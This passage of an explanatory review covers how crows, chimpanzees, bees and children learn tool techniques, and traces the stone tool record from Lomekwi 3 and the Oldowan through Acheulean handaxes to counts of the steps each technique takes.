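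Von Bayern's team doubted that the crows made their first joined tool by accident while poking a stick into a hollow tube to look for food. The birds pushed the parts together slowly and hard, without the quick up-and-down movements of a crow probing a hole, and took the finished tool straight to the box. The team still described the mental processes involved as opaque. They also compared the birds with Sultan, a chimpanzee that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had studied about a century earlier. Sultan took more than an hour to join two bamboo poles, and did so only after a person had put a finger into the hollow end as a hint.

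### Crows raised without a model

A crow's inherited abilities are easier to see in a bird that has never met a skilled adult. Kenward, Weir and colleagues (2005) reported in *Behavioural ecology* on four hand-raised chicks. Two watched their human foster parent use twigs to get meat out of holes, and the other two never saw anyone handle a tool. All four could get food with sticks by 79 days old, according to the University of Oxford's *Natural-born tool makers*. Corbeau, one of the untutored birds, also cut a working tool from a pandanus leaf less than three hours after first seeing the plant.

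Corbeau's tool was crude, and none of the four crows made the step-cuts that wild adults make. The other three only tore shreds off the leaves, but they had fresh leaves only briefly and might have made tools with more practice. If crows inherit the cut and the tear but not the stepped shape, learning would matter most for the feature that Hunt and Gray regard as an improvement, but four birds from one laboratory are too few to establish this.

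Kenward, Rutz and colleagues (2006), in *Development of tool use in New Caledonian crows*, found that the same birds, as chicks, made stereotyped movements resembling parts of adult tool use before they ever obtained food that way, so an inherited routine was developing before it was rewarded. But the tutored birds handled and inserted twigs more than the untutored ones, and preferred objects they had seen their foster parent handle. Watching seems to have directed their attention and effort without being necessary for the basic skill.

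### Copying a shape from memory

Young crows in the wild often use tools that their parents have made. A crow might remember such a tool and later make another like it, without ever attending to how its parent cut the leaf. Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues (2018), in *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, tested whether crows can work from a remembered shape in this way. They used paper and card, so that the birds could not simply repeat what they did with leaves:

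1. Eight crows learned to drop pieces of paper into a vending machine for food.
2. They then learned that the machine paid for card of only one size, either 40 by 60 millimetres or 15 by 25.
3. The researchers took these pieces away and supplied large sheets, from which each bird tore 20 pieces to put in the machine. The machine now paid out at random, half the time, so the birds could not discover the right size by trial and error.
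4. The researchers trained each bird on the other size and repeated the test.

Six of the eight crows tore significantly larger pieces after training on the large card than after training on the small one. The other two were juveniles. One adult, Emma, sometimes trimmed a piece that was too long before inserting it, and 39 of her 40 pieces were closer to the size that had earned food than to the other size.

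The large card had 6.4 times the area of the small one. The pieces that crows tore after training with the large card averaged only about 2.5 times the area of those they tore after training with the small one. Most birds seem to have remembered "larger" or "smaller" without reproducing an exact size. Jelbert and colleagues argue that crows would do better in the wild, because pandanus leaves tear in straight lines along their veins and a badly shaped tool fails to catch food.

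If crows can learn designs this way, they could copy the tool instead of the action. When a parent improved its tool, its young could copy the better design and build on it. This explanation is appealing because experimenters have found little sign that crows imitate. In an earlier puzzle-box experiment, trained demonstrators drew other crows' attention to the object, but the observers did not copy the technique. Learning from products works best when the method is clear from the finished object. This is largely true of a torn strip of leaf, but a novice cannot work out the precise steps that produced a handaxe from the finished tool.

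The experiment showed that crows can tear pieces to a size they remember, but not that they learn the size from another bird's tool. The crows learned the correct size from their own rewards, and they tore their pieces soon after a reminder. A young crow in the forest may have to remember its parent's tool for much longer.

Hooded crows, which are not specialised tool users and have no comparable tools, also seem to have this capacity. In *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template*, Smirnova, Bulgakova and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure with three rescued birds and concluded that they can make objects to match a remembered template. The sample is small, but if the result is right, this kind of memory is not enough to produce a tradition of toolmaking, let alone one that improves.

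### Can apes learn what they could not invent?

The equivalent dispute about apes is whether all their techniques are latent solutions. Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, defend the hypothesis that they are. They propose that each ape reinvents a technique with hints from others, a process they call socially mediated reinnovation.

The usual test is to give naive apes the materials and no demonstration. Bandini and Tennie collected cases from more than 200 papers in which animals used a tool in a way they had apparently never seen. In one experiment, two captive chimpanzees in separate groups began scooping with a tool, as some wild chimpanzees do. In another, at least three captive chimpanzees started pounding with sticks. Six captive chimpanzees at an artificial termite mound used a rigid tool and then a flexible one, although few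 attempts succeeded and most did not involve both tools. This suggests that a single ape could invent the sequence used in the toolsets of the Congo region, though not reliably.

A single animal that invents a technique without having seen it is enough to show that the technique does not require copying. Failure to invent it is much weaker evidence that copying is required, because a different animal or a longer trial might have succeeded. Successes by captive apes can also be ambiguous, because these apes see people using tools. An ape that has never watched another ape use a tool may still have had a human model.

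In *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, Kathelijne Koops, Soumah and colleagues (2022) tested a wild community at Seringbara, in the Nimba Mountains of Guinea. They supplied palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, nuts that were already cracked and, finally, Coula nuts, and filmed the chimpanzees with camera traps. The chimpanzees were interested at first but lost interest over several months, and none of them cracked a nut, according to Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*. At Bossou, only six kilometres away, chimpanzees crack nuts with the same kind of stones. In the University of Zurich's *Cracking Chimpanzee Culture*, Koops concluded that chimpanzees do not simply invent such a complex technique on their own, and that the Seringbara chimpanzees lacked a model to learn from.

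Claudio Tennie and Josep Call, who had proposed the latent-solutions hypothesis with Michael Tomasello in 2009, disagreed in a 2023 reply. They argued that tests on unmotivated animals cannot give interpretable results, and that a skill chimpanzees must learn when young has to be tested on young chimpanzees. AFP's *Copy or innovate?* (2022) had reported that Koops's team thought a lack of interest unlikely, since chimpanzees in neighbouring areas crack nuts. This does not fully answer the objection about motivation, because the neighbouring chimpanzees already know what is inside the nuts. The cracked nuts partly meet that objection, because they gave the tested chimpanzees a chance to taste the kernel without any work.

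Bandini and Tennie's review also contains evidence that chimpanzees can invent nut-cracking. One captive chimpanzee, which researchers meant to train as a demonstrator, cracked nuts with stones before they had shown it how. Field workers in Cameroon, far from the West African communities that crack nuts, found indirect signs of nut-cracking and argued that chimpanzees had invented it more than once. Together with the failure at Seringbara, these cases suggest that chimpanzees rarely invent nut-cracking but acquire it much more easily when others around them already do it. They do not show whether a young chimpanzee copies the hammering action or only learns to associate stones with nuts.

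A stronger test is to let animals fail at a task before showing them a solution. van Leeuwen and colleagues did this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a puzzle box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open and put the ball inside. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group and let the rest watch. Over the next three months, 14 others learned to work the box. Using network-based diffusion analysis, a statistical method for detecting social transmission, the team found that the skill had spread along the links between chimpanzees that associated with or watched one another.

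This trial is the best evidence so far that chimpanzees can learn from one another something they would not have come up with themselves. None of the 66 chimpanzees found the solution in the first three months, but that amounts to only about 16 chimpanzee-years, while a community of the same size would live through 6,600 in a century. An invention that a chimpanzee makes once in a thousand chimpanzee-years would probably not have appeared in the first phase, even though an individual could make it. The trial therefore shows that the solution was hard to invent, but not that a chimpanzee could never invent it alone.

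Defenders of the hypothesis can also say that the demonstrators taught their companions what to use and where, but not how. A chimpanzee that sees a ball go into a drawer and peanuts come out has learned which objects matter, and may then work out the movements alone. The experiment cannot exclude this. But if learning which objects belong together lets an ape acquire a three-step skill that the whole group had failed to work out, the skill could still spread and another ape could still improve it. For accumulation, whether learners copy an action or reinvent it with hints matters less than whether they reliably gain a skill they would otherwise have lacked.

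In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, van Leeuwen cautioned that this was only one study and said that people are much more inclined than chimpanzees to learn socially. For example, people readily adopt habits that seem to serve no purpose, while chimpanzees mostly do not. However, van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* that chimpanzees sometimes pick up such habits from each other.

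Bumblebees have passed a test similar to the one given to the sanctuary chimpanzees. Alice Bridges and her colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push one tab aside and then a second to reach sugar water. Untrained bees failed to open it in up to 24 days. The researchers trained some bees by giving them an extra reward after the first step, then paired these demonstrators with naive bees. Five of 15 observers learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step. As with the chimpanzees, a demonstrator may have shown them where to push more than how to push. A bumblebee colony lasts only one season and has no technology to pass on. If bees can learn what they are very unlikely to discover alone, that ability cannot by itself explain why human technology accumulates.

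### Puzzle boxes with easier and harder stages

In 2012 Lewis Dean and his colleagues tested directly for cumulative improvement, using a puzzle box with three stages that each built on the one before. An animal had to slide a door aside, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial to slide it further still. The rewards improved at each stage. Groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours and groups of capuchins for 53. Of 33 chimpanzees, one reached the third stage and four others reached the second. Two capuchins reached the second stage and none reached the third.

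Children aged three and four had the box for only two and a half hours. In five of eight groups, at least two children reached the last stage. The children told each other what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help got further. Dean's team saw nothing comparable in the chimpanzees or capuchins, and concluded that teaching, imitation and sharing explained why the children did better. Language was a further advantage, because one child could tell another to press the button.

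A low score on such a box could mean that animals have too few ideas, or that good ideas do not spread. Vale, McGuigan and colleagues, in *Why do chimpanzees have diverse behavioral repertoires yet lack more complex cultures?*, designed a task to separate these explanations. They tested 53 captive chimpanzees, 45 of them in eight groups and eight alone. The apparatus had four levels, each set with a food that the chimpanzees liked better than the one before:

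| Level | Food | What the chimpanzee needed | Solvers among the 42 group members who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrot | Its hands | 29 |
| 2 | Orange | A short stick | 20 |
| 3 | Apple | A longer tool, which it had to assemble or unfold | 4 |
| 4 | Strawberry | A long tool with a hook | 3, all by getting round the need for a hook |

Three further chimpanzees got the apple by reaching through the mesh or using long pieces of foliage.

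The chimpanzees in groups made 140 inventions, which the researchers defined as the first time an individual used a particular tool, or its hands, at a particular exit without having seen another do so. The inventors repeated only 72 of these, and chimpanzees who had watched reproduced only 27. Simple techniques spread better than complicated ones. Onlookers reproduced 35 per cent of the inventions that needed only hands, but 12 per cent of those that needed a tool.

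Three chimpanzees assembled a long tool and won food with it in front of their companions. All three had joined similar pieces in experiments at least three years earlier. No companion learned to make such a tool and use it on the third level. One used a tool that an experienced chimpanzee had already assembled, and two others put pieces together but did not use them on the box. In the first hour, only one chimpanzee, a female working alone, won an apple with an assembled tool.

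Groups of four to eight chimpanzees found more techniques and got more food than lone chimpanzees, which is unsurprising with more animals working on the same box. But the groups did not reach more complex solutions than individuals could, as accumulation would have required. Vale and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees built on their own earlier skills but not on one another's.

There was some evidence that onlookers reproduced the inventions of high-ranking chimpanzees more readily, which is consistent with the spread of moss-sponging from a dominant male at Sonso. Younger chimpanzees invented more than older ones. If low-ranking juveniles come up with many of the inventions while others attend mainly to high-ranking adults, a community could lose improvements that its members are able to learn.

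### Apes and children on the same tests

Children might outperform apes on cumulative tasks simply because they are better at mechanical problems. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested this possibility in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching a demonstration.

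Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks the children scored about 74 per cent, roughly twice the score of either ape. Human toddlers seem no better than chimpanzees at understanding objects, but much better at learning from people. Herrmann's team argued that humans evolved special social skills that appear early in life and give them access to the knowledge of their culture.

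Humans ran all of Herrmann's tests, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes from another. Chimpanzees might follow a chimpanzee's gaze or copy its actions more readily than a person's, which would widen the gap more on the social tasks than on the physical ones. Dean's and Vale's experiments avoid this problem because their chimpanzees could watch other chimpanzees. Those chimpanzees still learned little about the harder stages, so the difference in social learning is probably real, even if it is smaller than Herrmann measured.

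### What captive trials can miss

The age of the subjects is a serious limitation of these experiments. Young wild chimpanzees spend years watching older ones, while Vale's group-living subjects were aged 14 to 54, with an average of 33. Vale and colleagues acknowledged that these animals may have been past the age at which chimpanzees learn to combine tools. Crows may also need to learn toolmaking when young, since Corbeau made a crude pandanus tool as a juvenile, whereas adults without experience of such tools made none. There is little evidence on how such skills develop. Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, found only 47 studies of cognitive development in the crow family over 20 years, and classed only six as mainly about physical problems.

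An animal may also see a better technique but have no reason to adopt it. A chimpanzee that can already get orange pieces with a short stick may not find apple worth the effort. Bandini and Tennie's review includes an experiment in which a familiar way of getting food became much less efficient. Nine chimpanzees that had learned about a better method from others then switched to it, while hardly any without that information found it. Chimpanzees can thus adopt a better method when their old one stops working well. In most experiments the old method keeps working, so a failure to switch may partly reflect satisfaction with it.

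Captivity can distort experimental results. Regular meals and spare time could make zoo animals more inventive than wild ones, while a bare enclosure could make them less inventive. Bandini and Tennie excluded apes that people had raised or trained intensively, because such apes may copy in ways that others do not. They also excluded apes kept in deprived conditions, whose behaviour may not have developed normally.

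Even the longest of these trials was short compared with how long a tradition lasts. Vale's groups had eight hours with the apparatus, and the Chimfunshi chimpanzees had six months. Every animal in those groups lived through the trial, so no skill had to outlast the animal that invented it.

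## The stone tool record from the first flakes to the last handaxes

Hominin stone tools go back 3.3 million years, more than 700 times as far as the oldest chimpanzee tools that archaeologists have excavated. Even very slow improvement should have added up to a large difference over that time. The latest tools do differ greatly from the earliest, but most of the difference arose in the last fifth of the record. Before that, a technology could look much the same after several hundred thousand years.

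### Lomekwi 3 and what came before it

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. About 3.3 million years ago, hominins there knocked flakes more than ten centimetres long off very large cores, many of which also show marks from heavy pounding. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, thinks they used these tools to get or prepare food. The two main candidates for the maker are *Kenyanthropus platyops*, whose fossils come from the same area, and *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived to the north and south of it.

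Some archaeologists dispute the evidence from Lomekwi 3, and those who accept it disagree about how the tools relate to later ones. Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, compared the Lomekwi tools with early Oldowan ones and found that the two technologies differ. The Lomekwi cores are much bigger, and their makers struck flakes from fewer surfaces.

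Archaeologists are unlikely to have found the first site, so Key used the spacing in time of the known sites to estimate when flaking began. If Lomekwi 3 and the Oldowan belong together, the estimate is about 3.9 million years ago. Key warns that such estimates are more precise than the dates they are based on. Hominins may also have used sharp edges before they made any, by picking up naturally broken stones or splinters of bone. In that case, they would have valued sharp edges before making them, unlike the capuchins and macaques that break stones by accident and ignore the edges.

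### The Oldowan at Namorotukunan

An Oldowan knapper held a core in one hand and struck flakes from it with a hammerstone in the other. The earliest Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, dates to about 2.9 million years ago, according to Key. Hominins were making such tools in Algeria by 2.44 million years ago and in southern Africa by 2.22 million. Up to 15 hominin species lived at some point during the Oldowan. Early *Homo* is the usual candidate for the toolmaker in eastern Africa, but excavators at Nyayanga found *Paranthropus* teeth with the tools.

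Most early Oldowan sites preserve tools from only one period, but Namorotukunan, east of Lake Turkana, has three layers with tools, which Braun and his colleagues date to about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years ago. They excavated 1,290 pieces of worked stone there. Sharp flakes and fragments made up 79 to 94 per cent of the finds in each layer, so the makers probably wanted cutting edges. Cut marks on bone from the middle layer show that they butchered large mammals.

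The toolmakers selected their stone, using far more chalcedony, a fine-grained rock that breaks predictably, than they would have picked up by chance from the nearby river gravel. They also judged the angle of the core's edge well when deciding where to strike. But unlike later Oldowan knappers, they seldom turned a core to flake it from a new direction. These habits stayed nearly the same from the lowest layer to the highest, although the environment changed. Before the first tools appear, the area had palms, sedges and up to about 855 millimetres of rain a year. By about 2.7 million years ago, rainfall had dropped below 300 millimetres and wildfires had become more common.

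The estimate of how long the technology persisted depends on the dates of the layers. Archaeologists cannot date flaked stones like these directly, so they date the sediment around them. A volcanic ash near the bottom of the sequence is 3.44 million years old. Higher up, magnetic minerals in the sediment record a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field 2.61 million years ago. The lowest tools lie 2.3 metres below the reversal, the middle ones just above it, and the highest about two metres above it. Braun's team estimated the age of each set of tools from its position and from how fast the sediment probably built up.

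*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two metres of sediment between the upper two layers could have built up faster than that, because both layers have the same range of possible dates. In that case, the tools span less than 300,000 years, which is still a very long time. Even on the longer estimate, we have three samples from Namorotukunan for roughly 12,000 generations, and the excavators cannot tell what happened between them.

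Oldowan technology also persisted at Ewass Oldupa in Tanzania, where hominins returned repeatedly over 235,000 years. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* reports that the technology stayed uniform across habitats ranging from fern meadows and woodland to very dry steppe. A simple flake is useful almost anywhere, so hominins could move into new habitats without changing their tools.

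The Oldowan changed somewhat over time. Collections younger than 1.8 million years tend to have more flake scars on each core, and their makers turned the cores more often. But skilled knapping also appears early. Hominins at Lokalalei 2C in Kenya flaked stone with great control about 2.3 million years ago. The tools from OGS-7 in Ethiopia are about 2.56 million years old but resemble those made almost a million years later. These early sites are inconsistent with a steady growth in skill. Some groups may have improved their methods without passing the improvement on for long, or some may have had better stone.

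### Did hominins ever lose the craft?

Similar tools from widely separated dates do not prove that hominins handed the craft down, because they could have forgotten how to knap and later reinvented it. Key and his colleagues looked for signs of this in the dates of 91 Oldowan sites in Africa and found four periods with no known sites, each about 90,000 to 180,000 years long.

Starting from the site at the edge of each gap, they compared the gap with the spacing of the next five or ten sites. They then calculated how often a gap that long would occur if a single continuous process had produced all the sites, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from within each site's margin of error. The lowest probability was about 7 per cent, above the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so none of the gaps was unusual enough to suggest a loss.

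Flicker and Key had earlier applied a test of this kind to Lomekwi 3 and found no exceptional gap between it and the Oldowan. Key and colleagues inferred from this result and similar work on the Acheulean that hominins made stone tools in Africa continuously from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

Key and colleagues' analysis is good evidence against a loss of knapping across the continent for hundreds of thousands of years, but much weaker evidence against shorter or local losses. If one population forgot how to knap and its descendants worked it out again 5,000 years later, the dates would look the same. Key and colleagues think social learning is more likely, but accept that they cannot rule out routine loss and reinvention, which other archaeologists favour for the Oldowan. Either way, hominins kept making simple flakes for more than a million years and added little to the technique.

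### The Acheulean and its makers

The Acheulean began when hominins started striking large flakes and shaping big tools on both faces. According to Key, the first such tools date to about 1.75 million years ago, and a statistical estimate puts their true origin at 1.82 million. Some archaeologists put the beginning at about 1.95 million years ago, on evidence from Melka Kunture, a group of sites in the Ethiopian highlands. The last handaxes in western Europe and South Asia are between 350,000 and 200,000 years old, and some in eastern Asia are younger.

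About 20 specialists met in Paris in November 2025 to discuss what the Acheulean is, and found that they meant different things by the word. *What Is the Acheulean?* (Moncel, Cucart-Mora and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme that most of them could roughly agree on. In this scheme, the early phase is followed by a Large Flake Acheulean, from about 1 million to 500,000 years ago in Africa, in which toolmakers struck big flakes that needed little further shaping. The Late Acheulean, after 500,000 years ago, had more innovations and sharper differences between regions.

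The scheme does not fit everywhere. Many handaxes in eastern Asia date to the Late Acheulean, but an archaeologist judging by shape alone would probably place them in an earlier phase, so a crude handaxe is not necessarily an old one. Handaxes and other heavy tools make up only a small part of most Acheulean collections. The same people made many smaller tools and often continued to make Oldowan flakes and cores.

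Almost all researchers credit *Homo erectus* with the earliest handaxes. The makers of later handaxes are harder to identify because several kinds of hominin lived at the same time. The Paris group considered any link between a species and Acheulean tools a working hypothesis, even where fossils and tools are found together. They were most confident about the Bose Basin in southern China, where the handaxes are about 780,000 years old and *Homo erectus* is the only toolmaker proposed there at that date.

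### Making a handaxe

Modern knappers have worked out how to make a handaxe by trying it. The details vary with the stone, but the work usually goes like this:

1. The maker chooses a flat cobble or strikes a large flake from a boulder.
2. With a hammerstone, the maker hits the edge so that a flake comes off the underside, then turns the piece over. The hollow left by that flake gives a surface to hit, and the next flake comes off the other face. Repeating this around the edge produces a rough outline.
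3. The maker thins the piece by removing flakes that run well across each face.
4. Finally, the maker straightens and sharpens the edge with small flakes, sometimes using a softer hammer of bone, antler or wood.

Thinning is the hardest part of making a handaxe. A flake that stops short leaves a hump, which makes the next flake harder to remove, and too heavy a blow can snap the piece in two. Each flake also narrows the handaxe a little, so a poor knapper ends up with a small, thick tool. The knapper has to prepare the edge for a flake that will come off several blows later.

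Dietrich Stout and his colleagues tried to measure how much more complex it is to make a handaxe than a simple flake (Emory University, 2021). They recorded the sequence of actions in each task and looked for recurring patterns that would let a short rule describe a long run of actions. On this and other measures, making a handaxe was about twice as complex.

Archaeologists usually judge a maker's skill by how thin the handaxe is for its width, how straight its edge is, and how closely its sides and faces match. These criteria measure workmanship, but a better-made handaxe is not always more useful. At Melka Kunture, toolmakers could get obsidian, a volcanic glass with a very sharp edge, but made most of their handaxes from coarser rock. Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago*, suggest that the toolmakers sometimes preferred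 a durable edge to a sharp one.

### Did handaxes improve?

In *The influence of cognitive evolution on handaxe making skill in the Acheulean*, Muller, Shipton and colleagues (2026) tested the common claim that the handaxe stayed unchanged for a million years or more. They used three-dimensional scans of 1,108 handaxes to calculate how well the maker of each had thinned, shaped and sharpened it. The handaxes came from 12 sites in eastern Africa and the southern Levant that together cover much of the Acheulean.

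Skill rose during the first half of the Acheulean. The best-made handaxes in the sample first appear about a million years ago, and the team found no noticeable gain after that, although hominin brains kept growing. Differences in stone quality did not explain the pattern. Makers achieved a close match between the two faces more often than any other mark of skill, which suggests they were aiming for it. They achieved it routinely in the second half of the period.

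Muller's team think the early improvement probably reflects the evolution of the mind and hand. If so, it would not be an example of cumulative culture, because later makers would have been more capable individuals rather than people who had learned a better method. But the scans show only that the handaxes got better. A population could also have improved its technique without any change in its members' brains, or both could have changed together.

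Méndez-Quintas and colleagues studied the same early period at a much finer scale. They compared 64 handaxes from three collections at Melka Kunture, all more than 1.2 million years old. Two of the collections came from successive layers at Simbiro, and the third came from Atebella II, 3.5 kilometres away.

| | Simbiro, lower layer | Simbiro, upper layer | Atebella II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handaxes | 13 | 33 | 18 |
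| Stone | All obsidian | All coarse volcanic rock | Mostly coarse volcanic rock |
| Average number of flake scars | 39 | 16 | 43 |
| Share with a trimmed edge | 85% | 27% | 84% |
| Usual hammer | Hard | Hard | Soft |

At Simbiro, the older handaxes are more carefully worked than the later ones. The toolmakers in the lower layer used only obsidian and those in the upper layer used none, which could explain the difference. But the toolmakers at Atebella II worked mostly in coarse rock and still removed more than twice as many flakes from each handaxe as those in Simbiro's upper layer. The Atebella II toolmakers also often used a soft hammer, a technique that archaeologists usually report from sites less than a million years old.

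The handaxes from Atebella II were significantly more symmetrical than those from Simbiro's upper layer. One statistical method separated the three collections by overall shape, but another did not. Méndez-Quintas and his colleagues conclude that handaxes did not improve steadily over time, and that the stone available and the work to be done at each site mattered more. They cite a similar contrast from about 1.3 million years ago at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, where massive, roughly made handaxes lie just below a layer of very different ones.

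These results contradict the scans less than they may seem to. All three collections date from the period in which Muller's team found an overall rise, and skill could have varied greatly from one camp to the next while the average slowly rose. Sixty-four handaxes from a short period cannot show whether there was a trend over 800,000 years.

However, the variation at Melka Kunture makes such a trend harder to establish. Twelve sites over 1.5 million years is about one every 125,000 years. If neighbouring layers can differ as much as those at Simbiro, a few unusual sites could create an apparent rise or hide a real one. The scans help less than their number suggests, because handaxes from the same site share the same stone and perhaps the same few makers.

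Change can also accumulate without any tendency to improve. In a random walk, each step is the same size and goes up or down by chance, and the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, it is about 100 steps. If each generation of toolmakers changed its tools slightly in no particular direction, an archaeologist comparing an early site with a late one could easily mistake the result for progress or decline.

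Ceri Shipton, who co-wrote the scanning study, had examined both possibilities in a 2018 study of East African handaxes subtitled "Progressive Trends and Random Walks". The same record can contain a lasting rise in skill at one time and aimless variation at another. But an unrestricted random walk doesn't describe the whole Acheulean well. Over tens of thousands of generations, it should have taken handaxes much further from their original form than they went, so something probably kept pulling them back.

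The Acheulean may instead have had two stable phases, with handaxes varying around one level of workmanship until about a million years ago and around a higher level afterwards. This fits the scans about as well as a gradual rise that levelled off. To distinguish between the two, archaeologists would need many well-dated sites from the few hundred thousand years around the change.

Some evidence suggests a change elsewhere at about that time. *Technological innovations at the onset of the Mid-Pleistocene Climate Transition* reports greater skill and new techniques about 1.1 million years ago in the Nihewan Basin of northern China. But the timing varied. In 2026 Shipton and other colleagues reported a pronounced increase in handaxe skill in Britain about half a million years ago, long after the best handaxes appeared in the Rift Valley. Local people may have improved their technique, or more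 skilled people may have moved in.

The claim that handaxes stayed the same for a million years is therefore too strong for handaxes as a whole. It fits best in the later Acheulean of eastern Africa and the Levant, where workmanship seems to have levelled off for some 700,000 years. Even there, the evidence for stasis is strongest for workmanship, and handaxes still varied in size and shape from place to place.

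### Inventions outside the handaxe

Hominins could also have made progress without improving the handaxe. Key's review lists most of the following innovations, with the earliest dates for which he finds evidence:

| Innovation | Earliest evidence (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Bone tools made regularly | By 1.5 million |
| Use of fire | Possibly 1.5 to 1 million; certainly by 780,000 |
| Cores prepared to yield large flakes of a planned shape | About 900,000, in southern Africa |
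| Barbed bone points | By 800,000 |
| Stone blades and points | Perhaps 500,000, in southern Africa |
| Wooden digging sticks, spears and structures | By at least 400,000 |
| Levallois flaking, a more refined use of prepared cores | 320,000 to 280,000 |

If Key's date for barbed points is right, barbed tools are far older than the 90,000 years given in reports on New Caledonian crows. But a few early examples do not show that the technique stayed in use. Hominins may have invented barbed points, stopped making them and invented them again.

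The same problem affects fire, whose traces go back well over a million years but are scattered. MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues (2021), in *Middle Pleistocene fire use*, found that evidence of fire becomes much easier to see from about 400,000 years ago, at roughly the same time in many parts of Africa and Eurasia. They interpret this as the first sign that a cultural practice had spread widely between populations. If so, one group's improvement could by then have reached others far away, and would have been less likely to disappear with its inventors.

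The record for wood is much thinner. Popular Archaeology's *Early use of wooden tools by hominins* reports two 430,000-year-old tools from Marathousa 1, a former lakeshore in Greece. One is a digging stick, and the other is a small tool of unknown purpose. The apparent increase in woodworking after 500,000 years ago may partly reflect the few places where wood has survived.

Prepared cores are better evidence of one technique building on another. The knapper first shapes the surface of a core, then uses one well-placed blow to strike off a flake whose form is already mostly set. The early blows produce little of value and make sense only as preparation for the last one. Archaeologists disagree about when such planning began. Moore and Perston (2016), in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools*, mention claims that it existed about 1.6 million years ago,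 but warn that skilled modern knappers may read their own methods into ancient tools.

At Jaljulia, a Late Acheulean site in Israel, knappers sometimes treated a finished handaxe as a core and struck one large flake of a planned shape from it. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets these pieces as evidence of cumulative culture. This is plausible because the shaped faces of a handaxe already have the curve that a prepared core needs, so someone who knew how to make handaxes would have had less to discover. If so, the long Acheulean tradition produced a new technology even though the handaxe itself had stopped improving.

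Hafting, or fixing a stone to a handle, goes further because it combines separate skills. To make a stone-tipped spear, a person has to shape a point and a shaft and then attach one to the other, sometimes with glue. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first such tools in the Late Acheulean and argues that watching alone would rarely be enough to learn how to make them. Mesoudi and Thornton list this kind of combination among their extended criteria. Hafting appeared late, more than a million years after the first handaxes.

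Even taken at face value, the table lists only a few innovations between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago. It also combines the earliest finds from several continents, so probably no single population had all of them. The hominins of that time did add to their repertoire, but seldom, and archaeologists can rarely show that one addition led to the next.

### Counting the steps in a technique

Thinness and symmetry are of little use for describing blades or prepared cores, so comparing the whole record requires another measure. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the procedural units, or steps, in each technique. They wanted to know when stone technology became too complex for people to have produced it without cumulative culture.

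Paige and Perreault listed 33 possible steps in making stone tools and recorded which of them archaeologists had reported for each technology. A step counts once, however often the maker repeats it. They published the full data separately in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. The data contain 155 entries and draw on 100 archaeological sites.

According to Scientific American, a 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps to make. A three-step sequence might be striking a flake from a cobble, turning the cobble to strike from a new surface, and then chipping the edge of the flake.

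A blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19. Toolmakers in northern Europe at that time produced long, narrow blades by pressure, and a simplified version of the work shows where so many steps come from:

1. Open a block of stone and remove its rough outer surface.
2. Shape the block into a core with a flat top and tapering sides.
3. Strike small flakes from alternate sides to form a straight ridge down the core.
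4. Remove the ridge in one long piece, which leaves two parallel edges to guide the first blade.
5. Grind the rim of the flat top so that it will not crumble.
6. Hold the core firmly and press off a blade with a pointed tool, instead of striking it.
7. When the top becomes uneven, knock off a disc of stone to renew it, and carry on.
8. Trim the finished blade into the shape required.

Several of these stages involve more than one technique, so the total number of techniques rises quickly. Many steps are also useless without later ones. For example, the only use for a ridge on a lump of stone is to guide a blade, so a person who had never seen blades made this way would have little reason to make a ridge.

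Next, Paige and Perreault needed a baseline for what toolmakers could achieve without cumulative culture. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), they used the technologies of chimpanzees and other primates, stone tools made by people with no experience of knapping, and experiments in which the experimenters removed flakes at random. The sequences in this baseline had one to six steps.

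From 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, stone tools took between two and four steps to make, The Debrief reports, which is well within the baseline. From 1.8 million to about 600,000 years ago, when most handaxes were made, tools took between four and seven steps, so the most complex only just exceeded the baseline. After that, the number of steps rose rapidly, and many technologies far exceeded the baseline. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

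The count includes a repeated step only once, so a handaxe with 16 flake scars and one with 43 can have the same score. A hominin population might therefore spend half a million years getting better at the same five steps without raising its score. This is how Muller's team could find a rise in skill from the scans during a period when Paige and Perreault found little change in the count.

The baseline may be too high or too low. Novice knappers today have grown up with knives, axes and pictures of stone tools, so they may invent more than a person without any culture would. If so, the baseline is too high, and accumulation would seem to start later than it did. But most experiments are short, and a novice with years to practise might discover longer sequences, in which case the baseline is too low.

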